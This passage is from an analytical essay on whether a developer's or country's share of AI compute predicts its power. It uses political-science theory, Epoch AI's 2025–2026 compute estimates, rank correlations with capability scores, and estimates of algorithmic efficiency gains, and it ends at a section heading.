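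On 17 October 2026 DeepSeek updated a smaller model, V4.1-Flash. By DeepSeek's own figures, the new version scored 77 on a software test at about $0.20 a task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 74 at $6 to $12. Tamindir's *DeepSeek'in Yeni Modeli Bazı Testlerde Claude'u Geride Bıraktı* (2026) pointed out that Opus 5 still led on six of the eleven tests and that nobody had independently checked the results. Earlier that week DeepSeek's servers had been unreachable for about five hours. Some experts blamed a shortage of computing resources, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

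## The case that resources are not power

Buying chips and finding better methods both give a developer better AI, but neither makes anyone else do anything. Political scientists were arguing about this difference between resources and power long before AI, mostly in connection with armies and oil. America's defeat in Vietnam embarrassed analysts who ranked countries by their weapons and wealth. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin called such defeats "the paradox of unrealized power" and argued that analysts should blame their own estimates before blaming the losing side's leaders.

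### Power over whom, and to do what

Baldwin started from Dahl's definition of power, in which A changes what B does. He insisted that any claim about power state or imply its domain (whom A can influence) and its scope (which of their actions). A cloud company, for example, might be able to make a start-up drop a product but not make it replace its chief executive, and it might have no power over a court.

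Baldwin applied the same rule to resources. Whether an architect has enough material depends on whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral. A resource that helps in one setting can even do harm in another. Nuclear weapons may deter an attack, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them would lose.

Money is unusually fungible, meaning that its owner can turn it into almost anything else. Baldwin thought no political resource came close to being as fungible as money. Compute probably comes closer than most, since the same chips can design drugs, write software or look for flaws in a rival's network, and their owner can rent them out for cash. But a resource that can do many kinds of work doesn't necessarily give its owner influence over many kinds of people. A firm with a tenth of the world's chips can't use them to sway a court unless somebody with influence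 there wants or fears something the chips can provide.

When a country with great resources fails to get its way, people often say that its leaders lacked skill or will. Baldwin objected that this excuse is always available, so an analyst can use it to defend a ranking based on any resource, however irrelevant, after any outcome. He wanted analysts to estimate beforehand how likely a country was to use its resources skilfully and with real commitment. He also suspected that many losing countries had used their resources well enough, but that those resources didn't suit the contest, like someone who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker".

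His main example of bad practice was a formula by Ray Cline, a former deputy director at the CIA:

$$P = (C + E + M) \times (S + W)$$

Here $P$ is a country's perceived power, $C$ its population and territory, $E$ its economic capability, $M$ its military capability, $S$ its strategic purpose and $W$ its will. Cline gave the United States 35 points and the Soviet Union 67.5. Part of the difference came from $S$, which he scored at 0.3 for the Americans and 0.8 for the Soviets because he gave high marks for clear plans of expansion. Cline did include will and strategy in the estimate in advance. But his formula has no term for the country over which power is held, so the Soviet Union's 67.5 points would have to describe its power over Poland and its power over Brazil equally well.

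People who count compute can make similar excuses. Epoch AI may well be right to suspect that xAI used compute inefficiently on its Grok models. But if every disappointing model is explained this way, no result can count against compute share as a proxy for power. A fair test would require estimating each developer's efficiency before its next model appears.

Baldwin's argument still allows for proxies, because he accepted that analysts could group similar situations together and ignore remote ones. Compute share might be a good proxy for an actor's ability to train a leading model or to deny AI services to a particular customer. But Baldwin put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a resource works across many situations, which includes anyone who claims that compute will shape the global balance of power.

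### Power that needs no threat

In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) argues that holding compute is already a form of power. Ereli draws on the British scholar Susan Strange, who thought political scientists paid too much attention to one state making another do something. She was more interested in structural power, the capacity to set the framework within which others have to act. Ereli adds an idea from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman: whoever controls a hub that everyone relies on can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. A government that needs American chips may adjust its policies to stay on good terms with Washington without ever receiving a threat.

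This is a good objection to anyone who looks for power only in open confrontations. It gives less support to compute share as a proxy for power, because some of the most important hubs are in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML could stop a country from making the most advanced chips by refusing to sell it machines, yet ASML's share of compute would be close to zero because it holds almost no AI chips.

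Export controls are Ereli's first example of leverage from compute, and they also illustrate Baldwin's point that a resource can help with one aim and hurt another. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, congressional testimony published by the Brookings Institution, Chan (2026) said the controls had slowed Chinese developers but pushed Beijing into a far larger effort to make its own chips. Nvidia alone held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese-made chips had nearly 41% in 2025. If Chan is right about the cause, the controls worked but also reduced the United States' leverage.

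### Ding's account of how technology makes great powers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks which country gains most when a major new technology appears. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that how widely a general-purpose technology spreads matters more than dominance of the most important new industry, such as textiles or chemicals, which is the usual explanation for a country's rise. Electricity is a typical general-purpose technology because it kept improving, had uses in most industries, and worked well with other inventions. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), a podcast interview with Ding, applies the argument to AI.

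A new technology needs many ordinary engineers to spread through an economy. A factory or bank that wants to use the technology needs people who can adapt it to the firm's equipment and routines, and a few brilliant inventors can't do that for a whole economy. Countries pull ahead when their schools and training systems produce many competent engineers and make engineering knowledge more systematic. The technology then spreads through one industry after another, and productivity rises, often decades after the invention. This training came partly from night lectures at mechanics' institutes during Britain's industrial revolution, and from computer science degrees in the computer age.

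Ding's most useful case for judging compute share is Japan in the 1980s. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, so an analyst who judged countries by those industries would have expected Japan to overtake the United States economically, even with perfect data on electronics production. It didn't. Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity surged in the 1990s.

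Five scholars reviewed Jeffrey Ding's book in a journal roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), and Ding replied. David Kang argued that Japan had too few people to catch up with the United States, whatever it did with computers. Ding answered that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%. Those two figures can't be based on the same prices, because Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of American GDP per head would have made its economy a little over 40% as large. The 71% probably reflects the strong yen at the time. Kang therefore seems to be right about total size, but a small population doesn't explain why Japan failed to take the lead in productivity, which is what Ding set out to explain.

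Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, wanted Ding to say in advance which institutions spread technology well, instead of inferring it from the countries where technology spread. He concedes that he doesn't specify this. Until somebody does, defenders of the theory can blame a failed prediction on poor training almost as easily as the analysts Baldwin criticised could blame one on weak will. Daniel Drezner added that nobody has a reliable way to recognise a general-purpose technology early, so the theory may not apply to AI.

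Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book explains how technology helped Britain to lead in productivity, but doesn't completely explain why Britain became a great power. By Baldwin's standard, productivity is just another resource. Ding says in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that he focuses on productivity because economic strength is the most fungible kind of power, since a country can convert it into military strength and prestige. That is plausible, but Baldwin wanted evidence for claims of this kind.

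The theory also concerns whole countries over decades, so little of it applies to a company or faction trying to take over a government. Such a group wouldn't need AI to spread through the economy if it could control a few ministries and military units. Wide adoption might even make a takeover harder, because many other organisations would have capable AI too.

### The American and Chinese wagers

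Some analysts now see the United States and China as competing on different bets about what makes AI valuable. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), from JPMorganChase's geopolitics centre, says the United States is betting that the best models and hardware will bring an advantage no rival can overcome. It says China is betting that spreading cheap, adequate models through its economy, exporting them, and building AI into machines will matter more.

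Chan told Congress that the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and a race to build human-level AI. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion across three years. But he thinks Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, adoption, and physical uses such as robots. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a repost of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, argues that a lead in one area of AI doesn't automatically carry over to others. It suggests that American firms could keep the lead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms gain ground in cheap models and in applying AI to factories and machines. If so, America's 70% share of the world's compute would be a good guide to its position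 in advanced services, but not in cheap models or industrial uses.

Calling the Chinese strategy a "bet" makes it sound more voluntary than it is. Chan attributes the strategy partly to shortages of chips and capital, and he compares China's domestic chip programme to the Manhattan Project. The Chinese government wouldn't spend so heavily on getting more compute if it thought compute was unimportant.

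China won't necessarily win even if adoption is what counts. Ding concluded in his book that the United States was better placed to spread AI, because China lagged in software engineering skills and in how much its businesses used digital technology. Chan notes that America's Waymo and Tesla are widely seen as the leaders in self-driving cars, though he thinks American robot makers may struggle to match Chinese production.

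Having many foreign users isn't necessarily power either. JPMorganChase expects China to gain geopolitical leverage by supplying AI infrastructure to much of the developing world. But some users of Chinese AI depend on it very little. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, according to Chan, but anyone can download Qwen and run it on their own machines, so Alibaba can't switch it off. Baldwin measured dependence by what the user would lose by going without, and Airbnb could probably replace Qwen at modest cost. A government whose offices ran on a Chinese company's cloud would lose much more if it had to go without.

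### Whether AI could supply its own engineers

Ding's mechanism assumes that people have to learn how to use a technology before it can spread. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is different because it replaces workers and might therefore drive its own adoption. Factories needed people to rewire them for electricity, but an AI system might write the software that connects another AI system to a hospital's records. A country short of engineers could then use its chips to run the "virtual employees" in Heim's argument and have them do this work. In that case, compute share would partly measure a country's capacity to spread AI, which Ding says it leaves out.

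For this to happen, AI would have to handle its own adoption as well as the tasks firms adopt it for. A model that answers customers' questions well may still need people to connect it to the billing system, decide when it may give refunds, and catch its mistakes.

A shortage of engineering would also have to be the main cause of delay. If $f$ is the fraction of adoption time that goes on work AI can speed up, and AI does that work $k$ times as fast, then adoption as a whole speeds up by

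$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/k}$$

If engineering takes 60% of the time needed for adoption and AI makes engineering ten times faster, adoption would be about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant engineering would make it only 2.5 times as fast. The remaining time might go on winning regulators' approval, retraining staff or replacing machinery. A software company may have few such delays, while a hospital or steelworks probably has many.

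Finally, compute would have to limit the supply of AI engineers. If Chinese industry needed a million of them and China's chips could run five million, America's capacity to run 35 million wouldn't slow China's adoption of AI. Countries with hardly any chips could also rent AI engineers from American companies. They might then adopt AI as fast as the United States, but they would depend on American suppliers unless they could download a model good enough for the job and run it themselves.

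## Which compute counts, and how the shares compare with results

AI engineers can run only on chips that are installed and available for the work. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used only about a tenth of the compute then running, because cloud customers, search and advertising took much of Google's capacity. Google is far ahead of OpenAI if everything it owns is counted, but slightly behind if only Google DeepMind's use is counted.

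### The five largest developers

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. It guessed that the laboratories inside Google and Meta used about another 15%. So the five frontier developers (those training the most capable models) with the most compute probably used less than half of the total. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to running models that anyone can download, and to AI for images, robotics, choosing advertisements and similar uses.

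In September Epoch AI published a separate estimate for each developer. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX bought.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million running | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | Its own disclosure of electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | Google's chip stock and a partly guessed split |
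| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | A memo by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | Meta's chip stock and a guessed split |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | Company filings and data-centre records |

Together the five had 38% of running compute if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 47% if they take two. The longer delay also lowers the estimates for Google and Meta. So the claim that the five have less than half still holds, but it may not for long. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. At those rates, if Anthropic grew as fast as OpenAI, a combined share of 20% for the two companies would reach 40% in about two and a half years.

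### The evidence behind each estimate

OpenAI said that its data centres would have 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. To convert that capacity into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumed that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales that year. The mix matters because a megawatt of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips provides about 1.8 times as much compute as a megawatt of H100s. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending, was close to the first, at 1.64 million H100 equivalents.

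The figure for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. The memo is an awkward source because OpenAI had a reason to make itself look bigger than its rival. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was 42% of OpenAI's, but its electrical power in the memo was about three quarters of OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic grew mostly late in the year, or because it paid less for its chips, many of which Amazon and Google designed. Anthropic's total can't be very small, since an Amazon campus in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e.

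For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI started with the 3.42 million H100e that Google probably had running and estimated how Google divided them:

$$C_{\text{DeepMind}} = C_{\text{Google}} \times \left[c\,a + (1-c)\,b\right]$$

Here $c$ is the fraction of Google's compute that goes to its cloud business, $a$ is DeepMind's share of the cloud compute, and $b$ is its share of the rest. Google's finance chief has said that $c$ is about half. Epoch AI guessed 35% for $a$, mostly compute that serves Google's Gemini models to businesses, and 57% for $b$. These figures give DeepMind 46% of Google's total, or about 1.6 million H100e. Much of the remaining cloud compute goes to outside customers, including Anthropic.

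Meta owned 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's frontier laboratory used roughly half, and that the rest was used to select posts and advertisements. The evidence for an even split includes offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast, and the laboratory's true share could be anywhere from a third to four fifths. The SpaceXAI estimate is the firmest, because SpaceX is a public company and describes its two Colossus data centres near Memphis in its filings. Even so, Epoch AI gives SpaceXAI 635,000 H100e in its methodology and 615,000 in its announcement.

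Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. This may use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI doesn't pay for it, but counts the compute that cloud companies use to sell Anthropic's models, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for that. The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic depends a little on who pays for the compute under their contracts.

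### Experiments, final training runs and customers

The best published figures on how a laboratory divides its compute are for OpenAI. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training, and Epoch AI cites reports of another $1.8 billion for inference. According to Epoch AI, about $500 million went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, which was about 7% of all spending on compute and a tenth of the research and training budget. Most of the rest of that budget paid for experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. In 2025, as OpenAI's user base grew, inference took about half of its spending on compute.

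Compute for experiments affects the quality of the next few models, not just one as the final training run does. But Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost. A large research budget may therefore give a developer a lead that lasts only until rivals learn its methods. An advantage in inference compute is harder to copy, because a rival that learns the methods still lacks the chips to serve as many customers.

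Counting only final training runs would also make OpenAI appear to be cutting back on compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run, in 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5's. But over the same period, OpenAI's yearly spending on research and training compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

The developers' ranking may change if only compute for research and training counts. OpenAI used about 900,000 H100e for research and training at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind may have used around a million, judging by the $16.8 billion that Google's parent company spent that year on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research. Anthropic spent more than half its compute budget on research and training, which suggests at least 600,000 H100e, so it may have been closer to OpenAI in this compute than in total compute.

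### How quickly compute can move between uses

A company that can redirect its commercial chips has more potential power than its laboratory's current share of compute reflects. If Google gave DeepMind all the compute outside its cloud business, DeepMind would have about 2.3 million H100e, well above OpenAI's total. Adding the cloud compute would bring it to 3.4 million. Redirecting the non-cloud compute would damage Google's search and advertising products, and taking the cloud compute would also break contracts with paying customers. Google is unlikely to do either in normal times, but a government might force it to in an emergency.

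Developers may be unable to switch some compute to research, because they may have no say over the chips that cloud companies use to sell their models. Chips also differ in what they do well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia's H20 matches the H100 on some inference work with a seventh of the raw computing power, because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. A fleet of H20s could serve many customers but would be slow at training. Weak connections between chips are easier to fix, since upgrading the network usually costs 10–20% of the cluster's price.

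Chips that companies have bought but not yet installed are another reserve. At the end of 2025 they totaled 4–8 million H100e, comparable to all the compute the five developers were using. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, but a shortage of electricity can delay installation for much longer.

Colossus 1, which xAI built to train its own models, is the clearest case of compute moving quickly from one company to another. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the whole data centre, about 280,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. By the middle of the year Anthropic was using Colossus 1, which added almost a quarter to the compute Anthropic had in December, but SpaceX's share by ownership didn't change.

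Compute at short notice is expensive. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If these are Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, Google will pay about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 on long contracts in August 2025. Prices rose across the market in 2026, so the short notice explains only part of the difference. Still, an actor with plenty of money and few chips can rent a large stock within months if an owner is willing, and the actor's compute share beforehand would do little to predict this.

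### National shares and what they cover

Estimates of national compute shares differ in whether they count chips by location or by owner, and in how much of the world they cover.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Large clusters by location, in 16-bit speed; 10–20% of the world | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| The same clusters in H100e | As above | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 |
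| Colin Kahl, January 2026 | Compute that companies control; coverage not given | about 70% | about 10% | 7 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips sold by five leading makers, by owner | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | 13 or more |

Pilz and colleagues collected public reports on about 500 clusters, each of which, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading cluster. Their dataset includes 43% of Meta's compute but none of Apple's, less than 4% of Google's own chips, and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. They compared their Chinese total with an outside estimate and found they had captured 10–20% of it, about the same as for the United States. The national shares could therefore be roughly right, but they warn that adding a single system could change the distribution significantly.

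The American lead in these data grows from 5-fold to 7.7-fold when compute is measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) instead of 16-bit speed. A chip that can't calculate with 8-bit numbers counts for about half as much in H100e. The switch lowers China's total by more than 40% and the American total by less than 10%, so these chips apparently make up a much larger share of Chinese clusters.

Kahl's *Foreign Affairs* essay, reposted by QOSHE, doesn't describe the data behind his figures. Epoch AI works from sales, so it covers far more of the world's stock of chips than a list of known clusters can. Its data begin in 2022 and include only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. They also omit smuggled and rented chips, so the 5% figure probably understates what Chinese companies can use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that American companies often build data centres abroad, which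 is one reason shares by owner and by location differ. The United States leads on every measure, but its lead over China is more than twice as large on some as on others.

### Do the developers with the most compute have the best models?

If compute share is a good proxy for capability, the developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 should have released the best models in the following months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is a little less than a month of progress. This table shows each developer's best score as of three dates in 2026.

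| Developer | Compute rank, end of 2025 | End of February | End of June | End of August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 156.2 | 161.7 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 154.6 | 154.6 | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 155.0 | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| Meta | 4 | 133.0 | 152.6 | 155.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 152.1 | 152.1 | 156.2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If $d$ is the difference between a developer's two ranks and $n$ is the number of developers, it is

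$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation between compute and ECI is 0.8 in February, 0.7 in June and 0.6 in August. These correlations are weak evidence because they cover only five developers. Five developers can be ranked in 120 ways, and 8 of those match the compute ranking at least as well as February's ECI ranking did. A random ranking would therefore do as well as February's one time in 15, and as well as August's about one time in six.

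The result is fragile. In the same test a year earlier, using Epoch AI's compute estimates for the end of 2024, the correlation is 0.6 for models released by the end of June 2025 but only 0.1 for models released by the end of August. It fell mainly because xAI, which had the least compute of the five, released Grok 4 in July and moved up to second place.

The answer also depends on which compute counts. If the count includes every chip that Google and Meta own, but only the compute that the other three companies use, Meta rises to second place in compute and February's correlation drops from 0.8 to −0.1. The test supports compute share as a proxy only if the analyst knows, or guesses correctly, how much of each company's chip stock goes to its frontier lab.

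Whether Anthropic led in February 2026 depends on which OpenAI models are compared. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, ahead of the standard GPT-5.2 at 153.3 but just behind GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2, on the same day as Opus 4.6. The margins of error overlap, so Anthropic is best described as about level with OpenAI while using about two thirds as much compute. Anthropic took first place in June with Claude Fable 5, but by only 0.8 points. The Colossus 1 deal was a month old by then, so it probably contributed little to that model's training.

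Meta is the stronger counterexample. Its laboratory had about 84% as much compute as Anthropic, yet its best model in February was still Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025. At release, that model was more than 11 points behind Google's best, even though Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. Meta reorganised its AI work and recruited heavily in 2025, and by August 2026 it was about 7 points, or roughly half a year, behind Anthropic. Meta's compute may have helped the company recover, but it was a poor guide to the quality of its models for more than a year.

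Companies with successful models can also buy more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it reportedly planned to double its quarterly spending on compute to about $6 billion in the second. SpaceXAI had weaker models, and its parent company rented chips to Anthropic. A ranking by compute at the end of 2026 will therefore partly reflect who had the best models earlier in the year.

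Finally, all five developers are American. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) doesn't yet cover the leading Chinese developers, and including them would weaken the correlation. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3, slightly above the best scores of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as of the end of August. All Chinese companies together owned about a million H100e at the end of 2025, less than DeepMind alone was using. Moonshot probably had less compute than SpaceXAI. If so, adding it as a sixth developer would lower August's correlation from 0.6 to about 0.4.

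## Raw computation versus effective compute

Moonshot could keep up with developers that had far more chips if it got more out of each one. Analysts describe this with effective compute, which adjusts the raw compute in a training run for the quality of the developer's methods and data:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = g \times C$$

Here $C$ is the raw compute in FLOP and $g$ is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the developer's methods cut the compute needed to reach a given performance, relative to a reference method. If a new design needs half the FLOP of an old one to reach the same score, its gain is 2, and a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP with the new design is equivalent to a run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with the old one.

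To estimate a gain, researchers look for an old and a new model that reach the same score, and divide the compute of the first by that of the second. Suppose one model needed $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023 and another matched it in 2025 with $10^{24}$. The gain is tenfold over $t = 2$ years, so the yearly gain is

$$g_{\text{year}} = \left(\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/t} = 10^{1/2} \approx 3.2$$

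Older and newer models rarely have exactly the same score, so most estimates of efficiency gains have to convert a difference in scores into a difference in compute. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI looked at how scores rose with compute in other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to reach the higher score, and found a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Much of the uncertainty in such estimates comes from this conversion.

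### Shared and private gains

An actor's share of effective compute is

$$s_i = \frac{g_i C_i}{\sum_j g_j C_j}$$

If everyone's methods improve by the same factor, that factor multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and cancels out. A gain that only one developer has doesn't cancel:

| Developer | Raw share | After a fourfold gain for all | After a fourfold gain for B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
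| A | 60% | 60% | 37.5% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 12.5% |

B has a third of A's raw compute but a third more effective compute. Any private gain above threefold would have put B ahead. C's share falls by more than a third even though it loses no chips. An analyst with perfect sales records would still report the raw shares of 60, 20 and 20.

Outsiders can seldom measure directly how much one developer gains from its private methods, but they can estimate how fast methods improve across the industry and use that rate to calculate how much a developer loses by using old ones. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer whose methods are six months out of date has about 58% of the effective compute that a rival with the latest methods would get from the same chips. If it improves tenfold a year, the figure is about 32%. Raw shares of compute therefore become less reliable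 as efficiency improves faster, unless new methods spread immediately.

### How fast efficiency improves

Most later work starts from a rate of about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted text. They fitted a scaling law in which a model's error $L$ depends on its parameters $N$ and its training tokens $D$, and let the effective value of both grow with the calendar year $Y$:

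$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y - Y_0)}$$

This equation treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and more training text than it actually had. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, that amounts to a 22,000-fold gain, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. However, every gain observed in the data was smaller than 10,000-fold.

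The 2024 paper also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's February 2026 review, whose author worked on that paper, calls this assumption "clearly false" and cites a critique in which Parker Whitfill says the true growth could be up to nine times slower. The assumption is especially awkward for measuring shares because it rules out gains that labs keep private. If a gain is worth the same to every lab, it changes shares only when it is private.

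Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks, the same approach that underlies the ECI. They assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \log F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and $b$ is the quality of the recipe. To find $k$, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which applies one recipe at several sizes. Then they measured how fast $b$ rose among leading models. With an average $k$ of 0.168 and a yearly rise in $b$ of 0.297, the gain is $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about sixfold a year.

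The plausible gain from better methods ranges from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50. Small errors in $k$ change the estimate a lot because $k$ is in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2's $k$ of 0.20 gives a gain of about fourfold, while Llama 3.1's $k$ of 0.12 gives about twentyfold. With a lower $k$, extra compute seems to help less, so better methods must explain more of the progress. Each value of $k$ comes from only four models.

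*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, gives the highest estimate. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. For each of several scores on a public index, the researcher fitted a trend line to the models that had reached that score with record-low compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted toward the lines the researcher trusted most.

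| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64×, recalculated with newer data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, including later training stages | 16–60× | 2–200× around a forecast of 20× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training; a best guess after reviewing the others | 10× | 2–50× |

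Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also arrive at about threefold a year, but for running models. They used the prices that companies charged for models between April 2024 and late 2025 to calculate what it cost to run each one on a benchmark. Among models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at models that anyone can download and host, since rival hosts should keep profit margins thin. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a drop of about threefold a year.

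Because anyone can host these models, most of the gain is shared, so it barely changes anyone's share of the world's AI workers.

### Why the estimates differ

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post, cautions against being reassured by the agreement among several estimates near threefold, because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure and Amodei's guess of fourfold concern training, while *The Price of Progress* concerns running a finished model. The post attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which small, cheap models are trained on the outputs of the best models and so improve as those models do.

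Distillation also helps explain why catch-up looks so fast. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually leave out the compute that trained the original, which makes this look like a gain of more than thirtyfold. Since distillation doesn't help the leader reach new capabilities, multiplying the leader's compute by 60 each year would greatly overstate its progress.

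Better data may explain much of the rest. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts this, because the two designs don't look that different, and suspects that most of the improvement came from training data. It relies on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which argued that developers had moved from messy web pages to heavily processed text, often written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers cared about. Millidge did see signs in 2025 that new designs and training algorithms were starting to contribute more.

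Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* compares improvements in model recipes, from GPT-2 to the openly published OLMo-2, with improvements in public datasets between 2019 and 2025. The simplest reading of its results, which it calls naive, is that better data produced most of the progress up to 2024.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is more sceptical. He studied a contest in which programmers train a small model to a fixed error as fast as they can, with the data held constant. Combined with earlier improvements on GPT-2, the contest records imply a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. Including improvements in data raises this to roughly 2.2-fold. But some of that increase came from training models once on more text, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-2 many times on the same text. He suspects that higher-quality text, at a fixed quantity, accounts for only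 a 2- to 4-fold gain over the whole period. He thinks data may matter more on specialised tests, such as difficult mathematics.

This disagreement affects how well compute share tracks power. Public datasets make every developer more efficient and leave their shares of effective compute unchanged. Data that a company commissions from human experts makes only that company more efficient, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If data is the main source of efficiency, a large data budget could move a developer up the ranking by effective compute without any more chips.

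Some of the disagreement may come from double counting. Amodei's fourfold annual rate would give a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. He offered it as a current rate, so the true total would be lower if progress has sped up, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* still finds the implied total implausible. It suggests that he counts some engineering twice. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys so many more chips that they wait on one another and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then fix the problem and get back to 60%. This makes each chip 1.5 times as productive as it was just after the purchase, but only restores the level from before it.

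The post's warning about accounting is sound, although its author has never trained such a model and admits to being confused by Amodei's claim. H100-equivalents are already based on each chip's peak speed, so multiplying the enlarged fleet by a 1.5-fold "efficiency gain" would count the same improvement twice.

### Gains that grow with scale

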